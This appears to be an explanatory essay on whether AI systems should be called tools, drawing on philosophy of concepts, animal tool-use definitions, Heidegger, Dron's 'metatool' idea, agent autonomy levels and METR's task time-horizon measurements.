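# Is AI a tool? Widening the concept of a tool or placing AI in a separate category

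## What is the disagreement about calling AI a tool?

People commonly call artificial intelligence (AI) systems tools, as they do hammers, spreadsheets and search engines. In the ordinary sense, a tool is a thing a person uses to reach an end. Some recent AI systems fit that description awkwardly because, once given a goal, they choose and carry out many of the steps themselves. Writers disagree about what to do with the word. Some keep it and accept that a tool may act on its own. Others want to class these systems as agents, meaning things that act rather than things people only use. Still others see no conflict between how these systems work and the ordinary meaning of "tool".

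In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI is an agent and not a tool because it starts to make decisions that used to be left to people. Whoever had a printing press decided what to print, and whoever had the atom bomb decided which cities to bomb. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, whereas AI is a knife that can "decide by itself" (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

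In *AI is not an agent* (August 2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, responded to an earlier remark by Harari by arguing that AI is a tool. Margaryan's reason was that agents act with forethought and intention, and present machines do not.

People still decide to install an AI system, much as they decide to buy a knife, but Harari's argument is about the smaller decisions that follow. Someone who runs a printing press chooses every title, whereas a bank that installs a lending system chooses the system and leaves it to sort the individual applicants. His argument is only as strong as the case for calling that sorting a decision, and Margaryan disagrees with him on this point.

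### Three claims that cannot all be true

The mismatch comes out most clearly as three claims, each of which many people would accept if they heard it alone:

- Tools do not act on their own.
- Some AI systems act on their own.
- Those AI systems are tools.

By the opening claim, a tool does not act on its own, so a system that acts on its own cannot be a tool. The three claims therefore cannot all be true. Any two of them are consistent, but a person who accepts two has to reject the third.

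All three appear in everyday usage. The knife example relies on the idea that a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Among engineers, it is almost true by definition that some AI systems act: *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes AI agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. People still call these systems tools. The software company GitHub defines AI agents as "autonomous software tools" that make decisions, a definition that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes alongside a dozen or so rival ones. Within a few lines, Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) introduces agentic AI as tools that "actually do things", then praises Claude Code, a programming system, as an agent that plans and carries out software projects "rather than just a tool".

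Whether the contradiction is real depends partly on what "on their own" means. People still consider a dishwasher a tool when it runs unattended for an hour, but it follows a fixed cycle and selects nothing, whereas a coding agent picks steps that nobody listed for it. Autonomy here means the degree to which a system selects and carries out its actions without direction from a person. A system can have considerable autonomy and still take its final goals from somebody else. If "on their own" has the dishwasher's sense in one claim and the coding agent's sense in another, the contradiction is only apparent. If it has the coding agent's sense in both, the contradiction is real, provided that such systems do select and carry out their own actions.

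The main positions differ in which claim they let go:

- The widening option is the proposal to define "tool" so that it includes systems that act on their own. Its supporters give up the claim that tools do not act on their own. GitHub's phrase makes sense only on these terms, whether or not its writers had a definition in mind.
- The separate-category option is the proposal to stop classing such systems as tools and to treat them as a distinct kind of agent. Its supporters, Harari among them, give up the claim that those systems are tools.
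- Margaryan, and others who see no mismatch, deny that any present AI system acts on its own in the sense that counts.

Another view is that the same system can be both a tool and an agent. Its defenders also reject the idea that tools never act on their own, but they can do so without revising the concept of a tool. They can say that the idea was never part of the concept, and that people generalized too quickly from hammers and knives.

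### Is the disagreement only about a word?

One could naturally reply that everyone knows what AI systems do and that the disagreement is only about vocabulary. Separating a word from what people do with it helps in judging that reply. The philosopher Miranda Vilchis recommends distinguishing terms, concepts and the things themselves so that people can tell which they are arguing about.

The word "tool" can express more than one concept. When engineers write that an AI agent has "tool usage", they mean that it can call other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In that technical sense, the agent uses the tools. People use the ordinary concept when they class hammers and spreadsheets together, and the set of things that concept applies to is its extension.

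Two people can agree on what a word means and still disagree about which things it applies to. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers gives the example of two people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer but may mean exactly the same thing by "murderer". Harari says AI is not a tool and Margaryan says it is, but we can't tell from that alone whether they disagree about machines or about the meaning of "tool".

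People may also share a concept but hold different conceptions of it, which are interpretations that make the concept more precise. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) takes this distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that the one concept of justice allows for several conceptions, including his own "justice as fairness". One conception of a tool includes anything a person uses to reach an end. A stricter one also requires that the thing do only what the user has directed.

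Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. His opening example is William James's squirrel, which keeps to the far side of a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The speakers have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

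Chalmers offers a procedure for less obvious cases. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. Otherwise, it was probably verbal, except in rare cases where a concept is so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, they stop using that word too.

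Applied to AI, the procedure gives different results for different pairs of opponents. If Harari and Margaryan can't use the words "tool" and "agent", they still disagree, since he thinks that machines make decisions and she thinks that machines lack the forethought and intention that acting requires. If they can't use "decision" either, the disagreement shrinks, though probably not to nothing. Less remains of the disagreement between Harari and someone who wants to widen the concept of a tool. Both accept that some AI systems select and carry out actions without direction, and without the word "tool" it is hard to find any fact about the systems on which they differ.

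A variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit shows this clearly. Let tool₁ mean anything a person uses to reach an end, and let tool₂ mean any tool₁ that does not act on its own. A coding agent is a tool₁ but not a tool₂, and both Harari and a supporter of widening the concept could accept this.

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual view, which is that if the dispute is merely verbal, it should be declared over. But Chalmers himself allows that words sometimes matter. What counts as "marriage" or "murder" is in some sense a verbal question, and the answer changes people's lives. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" have associations that philosophers cannot remove by distinguishing two senses.

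"Tool" is a milder word, but people still draw conclusions from it. If something is a tool, then someone is using it, and what it does is that person's doing. Someone who thinks in terms of tool₂ and hears that a coding agent is a tool will also conclude, falsely, that a person chose each of its steps. So even after subscripts distinguish the two concepts, people still have to decide which one the plain word should express in manuals, contracts and laws, and in ordinary talk, where nobody uses subscripts.

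This also makes it less pressing to decide whether a widened "tool" would be a new concept or a new conception of the old one. Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, argues that philosophers of technology can leave such questions open. In his view, the potential for social disruption comes from changes in the inferences between concepts, whether or not any single concept has changed.

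### Conceptual engineering and conceptual disruption

Conceptual engineering is the field concerned with which concepts people should use. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, by Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, briefly defines it as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. Practitioners of conceptual analysis, by contrast, try to find out what a concept already means. Some contributions to the AI debate are conceptual engineering by this definition, even when their writers do not use the term. For instance, O'Reilly (2025) argued in *Jet Planes for the Mind* that it is *better for us to think of* AI as a tool than as a worker. One could accept this recommendation about concepts without supposing that it follows from any fact about how the software works.

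Hopster et al. illustrate such a project with the redefinition of "planet". People had long believed that the sun had few planets. Then astronomers with better instruments found many bodies similar in size to Pluto and expected to find hundreds more. They could have accepted hundreds of planets, but the International Astronomical Union instead redefined "planet" to exclude these bodies and Pluto.

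The standard objection to such redefinitions comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who criticised Rudolf Carnap's practice of replacing loose everyday meanings with exact ones. Strawson said that this changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Hopster et al. concede that the astronomers changed the subject, but reply that astronomy was better off with the new one. Likewise, someone who asks whether a coding agent is a tool, and is told that it is because "tool" now covers things that act on their own, may fairly feel that this answers a different question. Supporters of widening the concept therefore have to show that the new question is worth asking, as does anyone who would redefine "agent" to include software.

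Not every new device calls for work of this kind. The trouble starts with what Hopster et al. call conceptual disruption, a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. They distinguish three forms:

- In a conceptual gap, no existing concept fits the new thing.
- In a conceptual overlap, two or more existing concepts seem to fit it, and it is unclear which to use.
- In a conceptual misalignment, an existing concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values that its users hold on reflection.

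The usual example is brain death. For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat too, so doctors rarely had to ask which of the two determined death. In the middle of the twentieth century, mechanical ventilators, which pump air for patients who cannot breathe unaided, made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after their brain had stopped working. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes such patients as dead by the standards of unaided breathing and brain activity, but alive by the standard of heartbeat.

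Clinicians and relatives did not know what they owed to a person in that state. They were unsure whether switching off the machine would be killing or letting die, and whether surgeons could take the organs. The response was a new concept, brain death, and rules about how to treat the patients it covered. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel study the episode in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* as a historical case of moral uncertainty that followed a new technology.

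Philosophers have described brain death as both an overlap and a gap, because resolving the overlap left a gap. At first, "alive" and "dead" could each be applied to the same patient, though nobody can be both. Doctors then came to define death by the loss of brain activity. That settled the conflict but left no name for a dead person whose heart was beating, and "brain death" filled that gap. There would have been a misalignment instead if hospitals had gone on counting everyone with a heartbeat as alive. Nobody would have been confused about how to apply the word, but using it that way would have committed doctors to ventilating patients without end, which many of them might on reflection have thought wrong.

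The concept of brain death restored something that ventilators had upset, namely a workable line between the living and the dead and a shared understanding of what follows from being on either side of it. Calling this progress is misleading in one respect, because nobody needed the concept before ventilators, and earlier doctors' idea of death was not defective for lacking it. Hopster et al., among them Guido Löhr, allow for this when they say that conceptual engineers may be trying to keep a concept's function going, or to prevent it from failing, as well as to improve it. Such work is called conceptual adaptation. It aims to keep a whole conceptual scheme usable after circumstances have changed, sometimes by defending an old concept against pressure to alter it.

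Philosophers who take this approach to AI have mostly asked whether such systems are agents or objects. In *Introduction*, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues ask whether a humanoid robot is a person or an inert machine. Extending the approach to "tool" is this report's own step, and it is still open whether the case is an overlap, a gap or a misalignment. It is an overlap if "tool" and "agent" both seem to fit a coding agent. That is harmless if the two concepts are compatible, as "brown" and "dog" are, and a problem only if being a tool rules out being an agent. It is a gap, and calls for a new concept, if the system is too active for a tool and too dependent for an agent. It is a misalignment if people apply "tool" without hesitation, but doing so leads them to look for a human choice behind steps where there was none. A misalignment is the easiest of the three to miss, because nobody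 involved is unsure about the word.

If the two sides are proposing ways to adapt the concept of a tool, each has to show that people who accept its definition can still do what they previously did with the word "tool" and related words. Neither side has to discover the true nature of tools.

### Four tests for a proposal

Conceptual engineers have not agreed on a list of standards. Hopster et al. mention several candidates, including accuracy (concepts that "carve nature at its joints") and the social and political aims that the philosopher Sally Haslanger puts first. The four tests below are a working list for comparing proposals about "tool", and none of these authors proposed them.

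1. Does the proposal sort clear cases correctly? A hammer is a tool and the carpenter is not. A definition that gets either of these wrong is in trouble before anyone mentions AI.
2. Does it keep the inferences people rely on? From "this is a tool" they infer that it has a user, and that the user chose what it did. A proposal may keep the word and lose the inferences, in which case it has preserved less than it seems to.
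3. Does it survive technical change? Breathing was a good sign of life until the ventilator. A definition of "tool" that turned on whether a product asks for permission before each step could change its verdict when a customer changed a setting.
4. Does it leave related concepts intact? "Tool" belongs with "user", "agent" and "responsibility", and a change to one can force changes to the others. "User" is already moving: *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so that one system can be a user and something in use at the same time.

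A proposal can do well on one test by doing worse on another, and the list doesn't establish how much each test should count. For example, astronomers defined "planet" to accommodate later discoveries, but their definition excluded Pluto, which most people had thought was clearly a planet.

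## What makes something a tool?

The ordinary sense of "tool" doesn't specify whether the user has to hold and guide the thing while it works or can simply switch it on. Researchers who study animals have argued over how much the user must do for half a century, because they had to decide which reports of crows, otters and chimpanzees counted as tool use. Philosophers have described tools in other ways, as things that extend the body, serve a function or belong to a setting of related things and tasks.

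### How animal researchers define tool use

Benjamin Beck's *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980), a catalogue of reported cases, contains the definition that later researchers usually start from. Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Impacted Bones*, print its wording beside that of its rivals. On Beck's definition, an animal uses a tool when it meets all of these conditions:

- It employs, outside its own body, an unattached object from its environment.
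- It does so to alter more efficiently the "form, position, or condition" of another object, another organism or itself.
- It holds or carries the object during use or just before.
- It is responsible for the object's "proper and effective orientation".

These are conditions on using a tool, so a stone is a tool only while an animal is using it. In everyday speech, however, a hammer in a drawer is still a tool. Definitions of this type also involve three things, which *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) describes as a subject, a tool and a target. A climber who grips a ledge is using an object, but not to act on anything else, so the ledge is not a tool.

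Much of the argument has been about a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Beck did not count this as tool use, but commentators disagree about why. *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007) says he excluded the lever because it is fixed in place and the rat does not carry it. *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) says his reason was that the rat does not understand how the lever is connected with the food. Dani and Ramsey, discussing a later version of the definition, attribute the exclusion to a lack of dexterity and control. The reason matters for machines. Someone who presses the start button on a dishwasher knows what will happen, so the dishwasher would count as a tool under a test of understanding but not under a test of carrying or dexterity.

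St. Amant and Horton concluded that Beck's requirement that a tool be "unattached" matters only because attachment usually limits how well an animal can control an object. They compared three birds, each with food at the bottom of a tube. The first pulls up a string tied to the food, and few people would call the string a tool. The second dips a loose hook into the tube and lifts out a small bucket by its handle, which is clearly tool use. The third does the same with a hook that hangs from an anchored string. Beck's definition excludes this third case because the string is attached, although the bird swings and aims the hook much as it would a loose one.

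They had a similar complaint about the word "condition". A chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has altered its own condition, in that it now has a hat on, and hardly anyone would call that tool use. Meanwhile a gorilla that tests the depth of a pond with a stick alters nothing relevant, and most researchers do call it tool use. On their own definition, which appeared in the journal *Animal Behaviour* in 2008, the user exerts control over a "freely manipulable external object" with one of two goals:

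- to alter the physical properties of a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction", such as striking or scraping;
- to mediate "the flow of information" between the user and its environment, or between the user and other organisms.

St. Amant and Horton's definition excludes the hat, because it just sits there, and includes the gorilla's stick, because it carries information. Beck's test was whether the animal was responsible for the object's orientation, which has a yes or no answer. St. Amant and Horton replaced that with control, which comes in degrees. A monkey that knocks branches loose as it flees is not using tools, even if the branches deter a pursuer, but a chimpanzee whose stone slips from its hand and still hits the nut is using one. A heron that scatters biscuit on the water to attract fish falls somewhere between these cases, and they point out that people do not usually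 describe a hunter's salt lick as a tool either. They do accept thrown and dropped objects if the user controls the trajectory, so an object can still serve as a tool after it has left the hand.

In 2011 Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup joined Beck in revising his definition. They allowed "manipulable attached" objects, which include the hook on the string. They also required that the user hold and "directly" manipulate the object "during or prior to use", where Beck had written "just prior". *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* describes a debate over whether holding should be required, since many animals cannot hold a tool in a hand or mouth. Dani and Ramsey mention crocodilians that lure birds with sticks balanced on their snouts.

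One reason to define animal tool use by holding is that observers can see an animal hold and turn a stick but cannot see what it intends. Metapsychology's review of the 2011 edition of *Animal Tool Behavior* explains that holding and manipulation provide observable evidence of the animal's aim. A carpenter can say what a hammer is for, so nobody needs such evidence. If holding matters mainly as a sign of purpose, it may not be part of the concept of a human tool, and the fact that nobody can hold a chatbot is a weaker objection to calling it a tool than it seems.

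The requirement to manipulate a tool directly is hard to apply even to simple human equipment. Dani and Ramsey report that Shumaker, Walkup and Beck classed hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use but put the rifle under "construction", together with nests. They reasoned that the shooter never handles the bullet directly and is not responsible for every connection between rifle, bullet and animal. Dani and Ramsey object that shooting is much more like throwing a spear than like building a nest. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck's reasoning would also seem to exclude a nail gun.

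Researchers have also long disagreed about whether a living thing can be a tool. The zoologist John Alcock's 1972 definition allowed only inanimate objects. Beck dropped that restriction, and under the 2011 definition, a macaque that holds up an infant to ward off an attacker is using the infant as a tool, in this case a shield. Qin and colleagues, who needed a definition for robots that pick up screwdrivers and knives, restored the restriction. The animate object a robot would most likely manipulate is another robot, and they thought this belonged to the study of multi-agent systems because the robots would have to synchronize and communicate. Roboticists thus had a reason, unrelated to chatbots, to stop calling a machine a tool once it has to coordinate with its user.

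Researchers have not settled on a definition of a tool. Dani and Ramsey cite a 2013 comparison of the most highly regarded definitions, which found no criterion common to all of them. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes Beck's admission that after 15 years of trying he had "not been totally successful". St. Amant conceded in a 2012 post for Oxford University Press that his and Horton's definition was no simpler than Beck's, and that it was hard to say whether wasps have "goals".

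Some researchers doubt whether such a broad category is worth having. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which Teschke and colleagues gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, woodpecker finches that do not, and a related species that never does. The tool users were no better at the physical problems and did better on only one general learning task. A biologist can therefore infer little about a bird's intelligence from its tool use. Fragaszy and Mangalam (2018) proposed a narrower category, "tooling", in which the animal must grasp the object and act on the target with body and object as one system. Tooling is easier to measure, but it excludes throwing a stone, which early researchers considered a standard case of tool use. Dani and Ramsey would keep both categories. They sort tool use by whether the animal keeps hold of the object or releases it, and by whether the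 effect is mechanical or informational. The material that ground squirrels throw to distract snakes from their burrows is a released informational tool. An AI agent would be in the same group, if it fits the scheme at all.

### Tools as extensions of the body and of intention

The primatologist Jane van Lawick-Goodall gave an early definition of a tool as a "functional extension of mouth or beak, hand or claw". The nineteenth-century philosopher Ernst Kapp had already proposed a similar idea, calling tools "organ projections". He described a hammer, for example, as an arm improved for a particular purpose. *More than a tool* (Miroslav Vacura, 2025) traces this idea from Kapp through two later writers. Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind man who feels the pavement at the tip of his stick and no longer notices the stick. Don Ihde made the same observation about a dentist, who feels the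 tooth and not the steel probe.

On this account, a tool is outside the body and extends something the body can already do, and a practised user attends to the tool's far end. The last condition has some experimental support. St. Amant and Horton cite work by Iriki and colleagues on macaques, whose brains appeared to incorporate a tool into their representation of the body. The account can also include engine-powered machines. Vacura counts the construction crane as a tool because an experienced operator thinks about the hook and the load and is hardly aware of the levers.

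Industrial robots fit this account less well, since nobody feels anything through a robot that welds car doors on its own. Vacura still calls such a robot a tool because people planned its every movement in advance. This changes the account, because the robot extends its programmers' intentions rather than anyone's body. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, the blogger hilariusbookbinder suggests a related condition, that a tool must increase a person's agency. Someone who rakes leaves, for example, is still the one clearing the yard, and the rake makes the work quicker.

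Vacura thinks systems based on neural networks are harder to classify as tools. Their makers can train them towards a goal but cannot plan, or fully explain, what they do. He compares them with dogs, which people breed and train for human purposes without controlling everything they do, and concludes that these systems are tools in the same sense as dogs but also something more. A driving aid that anticipates and corrects a person's movements might still work as an extension in Merleau-Ponty's sense, but Vacura thinks a conversational model mostly would not.

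Vacura therefore uses predictability to decide what counts as a tool. Something can work independently and still be a tool, as the welding robot does. This criterion is debatable, because a person who rolls a die to make a fair choice cannot predict the result, yet the die is no less useful to them. Vacura could answer that this person wants an unpredictable number, whereas someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has a fairly definite result in mind and may get another. That seems right, but it changes the condition to reliably doing what the user wants, and a blunt saw also fails that condition even though it is still a tool.

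### Tools as things with a function

On a simpler view, a thing is a tool because of what it is for. Artefacts are things that people make on purpose, usually to serve a function, and it is natural to sort them by that function. Corkscrews, for example, are for removing corks, whatever their shape. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a tool as an instrument "of manual operation" and an instrument as an object used for a given purpose.

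A tool's function can come from its maker or its user. If it comes from the maker, a screwdriver is a tool for driving screws even while it is in a box, and even if its owner only opens paint tins with it. If it comes from the user, the screwdriver is a tool for opening tins when someone uses it that way, and a stone that nobody made can be a hammer. Definitions of animal tool use have to rely on how the object is used, because most objects that animals pick up have no maker.

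Without the word "manual", the account covers too much. Qin and colleagues considered saying that a robot uses a tool whenever it uses an object in its environment to achieve a goal, but rejected this because a robot that stored food in a refrigerator or stood on the floor would then be using a tool. They instead required the robot to attach the object to the working end of its arm, which is a version of Beck's holding condition. The blogger hilariusbookbinder is unsure whether pacemakers, the sun and gut bacteria are tools, but observes that putting "manual" back makes the account too narrow, because people speak of reason as a tool.

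AI systems count as tools under the function account. Developers make coding agents to write software, and customers use them for that. The account concerns what a thing is for, so it doesn't matter that nobody designed the particular steps a trained system takes. The account therefore removes the mismatch, but only by using a definition that Qin and colleagues had already found too loose to distinguish a screwdriver from a floor.

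### Heidegger: tools and their surroundings

Martin Heidegger thought that people understand tools by using them, and that a list of a tool's properties misses this. He called them *Zeug*, which translators render as "equipment" or "useful things". Vacura explains that a useful thing is "something in order to", so it always refers to something beyond itself and can be what it is only within a "totality of useful things". A hammer is for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and the boards are for a shed or a table. In a world with nothing to fasten, an object with the same weight and shape would not be a hammer.

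Heidegger distinguished two ways of relating to a thing such as a hammer. While the work goes smoothly, the hammer is "ready-to-hand", and the carpenter thinks about the job. If the handle breaks, the hammer becomes "present-at-hand", an object to inspect. The blogger hilariusbookbinder gives the modern examples of a pair of glasses, which the wearer forgets, and a new bandsaw, which the blogger had to concentrate on fully when making the first cut. The blogger's complaint that Heidegger never defines a tool is fair. Still, his account suggests that a thing counts as a tool for somebody when it is for something, has a place among other useful things and the tasks they serve, and recedes from attention in skilled use.

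A coding agent has such a place, since it is for producing software and belongs with code repositories, test programs and lists of bugs as a hammer belongs with nails. Programmers who check every line it writes are attending to the agent and its output, much as the owner of a new bandsaw attends to the saw, and Heidegger would still have called the saw equipment. His description does not require the user to supply the movement. The difficulty is that the agent also takes up other equipment to do things, and in the examples above only a person does that.

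### Dron's distinction between tools and appliances

Jon Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada who studies learning and technology, gives an account that is closer to everyday speech. In *Just a metatool?*, he lists five attributes of a tool:

1. It is an object, which may be physical, digital or even a procedure.
2. Someone uses it for a purpose or designed it for one.
3. It can extend the capabilities of an actor, typically a person.
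4. The actor may perform an organized action, or a series of them, with it.
5. Those actions cause changes to something other than the tool.

A pebble is a tool if someone sharpens a knife with it, but not if it is part of a block of concrete, because nobody is doing anything with it there. A dish sponge is a tool, but Dron considers a dishwasher an appliance. Loading a dishwasher takes some skill, but the machine does all the washing, which is its purpose. In his terms, the organization that the maker built in has entirely replaced the user's own. Vacuum cleaners are a mixed case because the suction works by itself but a person steers the hose, and shops sell the attachments as "tools". Many power tools are also still called tools because people have to do something with them.

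Dron applies this to people and animals too. A call-centre worker who reads from a script is more like an appliance than a tool. A shepherd's commands, treats and training methods are tools, but Dron is reluctant to call the dog a tool, because the dog does the herding. Generative AI is in the same position as the dog. The user's prompts are tools that act on the AI, which then does the work autonomously.

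He does not call AI an appliance, though, because people designed and can understand what a dishwasher does, but not what a generative AI does. Such systems also use tools of their own, including web crawlers and programming languages. They still act on their users' intentions, so he also rejects "co-worker" and "partner". He calls them "metatools", things that use tools to do people's bidding. (Animal researchers already use "metatool" differently, for example for a stone that a chimpanzee wedges under its anvil to steady it.) He worries that people who think of AI as a tool will overestimate their own part in the result, believing they are amplifying their own abilities when they are using the machine's.

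Dron says he is unsure about much of this, and his account has two weak points. First, the five attributes do not exclude a dishwasher. It is an object designed for a purpose, it extends what a household can do, people perform a series of actions with it, and it changes the dishes. To exclude it, Dron needs an additional principle, that the user rather than the machine must organize the main work. Second, he does not apply that principle consistently. He accepts that a search of the files on his own computer is a tool, because the results should be "entirely determinate", but denies that Google Search is one, even though the user types some words and waits in both cases. He distinguishes the two searches by their predictability and by whose interests they serve, but a dishwasher is predictable and serves its user's interests.

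### The accounts applied to seven cases

The table applies these accounts to seven cases. Some verdicts are the writers' own, such as Dron's on the dishwasher and Vacura's on language models. The rest come from applying the accounts' conditions, and a few of these cases could be judged differently.

| Account | Hammer | Mousetrap | Thermostat | Dishwasher | Sheepdog | Chatbot | AI agent | What excludes the AI agent |
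|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck (1980) | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No | No | No | The user must hold and orient the object |
| Shumaker, Walkup and Beck (2011) | Yes | Probably | No | No | No | No | No | The user must hold and directly manipulate the object |
| St. Amant and Horton | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | Left open | Doubtful | Probably not | The user must control a freely manipulable object |
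| Extension of the body | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mostly no | No | The user must act or feel through it |
| Extension of intention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | In part | People must be able to plan what it does |
| Function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Heidegger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Dron | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | The user must organize the main work |

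The mousetrap is a useful case because it is old and simple, and it works unattended. Beck's wording requires the owner to have held it "just prior to use", which is doubtful if the trap springs hours after it was set. The 2011 wording requires only that the owner held it at some earlier time, so the trap probably qualifies, unless one objects, as with the rifle, that nobody directly manipulates the spring. For St. Amant and Horton, the snap is a dynamic mechanical interaction, but a baited trap also resembles the salt lick, which they were inclined to exclude. On Dron's principle, the trap is a small appliance.

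Sheepdogs are hard to classify for a different reason. Beck and his later co-authors did not object to living tools, but a shepherd does not hold the dog. St. Amant and Horton set aside social tool use, in which one animal acts on a second to influence a third, and a shepherd, a dog and a flock fit that description. People have disagreed about such cases since antiquity, when Aristotle counted a ship's look-out man among the helmsman's living tools.

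A chatbot fits slightly better than an AI agent on two rows of the table, most clearly on St. Amant and Horton's definition. A chatbot mediates information between the user and the world, as the gorilla's stick does, and a user who reads each reply before typing again keeps a fair amount of control. An agent that runs for an hour on a single instruction gives the user much less control, because the instruction does not determine what the agent does in the way a throw determines a stone's path.

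Several of the conditions that exclude AI agents from being tools also exclude familiar machines. Anyone who says that AI is not a tool because nobody holds it, or feels the world through it, has to say the same of a thermostat. Dron accepts that dishwashers are not tools, which makes his view more consistent than the view that AI is the first machine the word doesn't fit. On these accounts, the concept has fit poorly since automatic machines first appeared, and people have managed by calling such machines appliances or by using "tool" loosely.

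The exception is the requirement that people be able to plan what the thing does. A dishwasher meets it and an AI agent does not. It is also the condition closest to Harari's complaint about a knife that decides for itself. But it separates AI only from other machines, since people cannot plan what a sheepdog does in that way either, and shepherds have not needed to agree on whether the dog is a tool. Machines that use tools are not new either. The robots that Qin and colleagues surveyed use screwdrivers and scissors, and the simplest kind in the survey is a robot programmed to cut pizza with one particular knife.

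## What do AI systems do that strains the concept of a tool?

People who say that an AI system "acts on its own" may mean quite different things, and some are much better supported than others. The phrase covers at least five claims:

- The system works without step-by-step direction.
- It chooses the means to its goal.
- It sets intermediate goals.
- It does things its operator did not authorise.
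- It chooses its final goals.

One of these can be true without the others. A dishwasher runs without direction but chooses nothing. A satellite navigation system chooses a route, but the driver picks the destination and can ignore the advice at every junction. "Chooses" need only mean that no person fixed the step in advance and that the system selected it based on what it found. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for agency.

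### Working without step-by-step direction

Many current AI systems can act without a person approving each step. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, includes this ability in its definition of an autonomous AI agent. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Li, Shu and colleagues judge that OpenClaw can break a complex goal into steps and carry it out from start to finish. People who cannot program have installed it, so agents of this sort are no longer confined to software companies.

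How much direction a system gets also depends on how its developers set it up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and applies each level to the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The model and the software it can use to browse the web, run code and write documents are the same at every level.

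1. The user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and offers to complete lines of code.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
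3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, but asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but cannot take over.
4. The user is an approver. The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a yes to the format it has selected for the report.
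5. The user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report, with analysis and figures, and changes its plan when it meets obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

These are sketches, not test results, but they make it hard to say once and for all whether a given product is a tool. Under Dron's principle that the user must organize the main work, the agent is a tool while the user is its operator but no longer one by the time the user is a consultant, even though the model and its software have not changed. Some engineers already use "tool" this way. Li and colleagues cite a scale from Interface EU whose lowest level, "tool mode", requires an instruction for every action.

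How much an AI system can get done without direction strains the concept of a tool more than the mere fact that it works unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and runs in the background all day, processing large numbers of sums. The agent has a high level of autonomy, but it strains the concept hardly more than a dishwasher does.

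### How long a task can systems complete unaided?

The best-known figures on the length of tasks AI models can complete are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR, a non-profit evaluator, updates as it tests new models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

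To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times (using the geometric mean). It then runs the AI agent on each task six times. The agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

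Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The horizon is shorter when more reliability is required, and a chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model at about four hours for 80% success. Naam also reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models by extrapolating from Anthropic's own index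 of capabilities.

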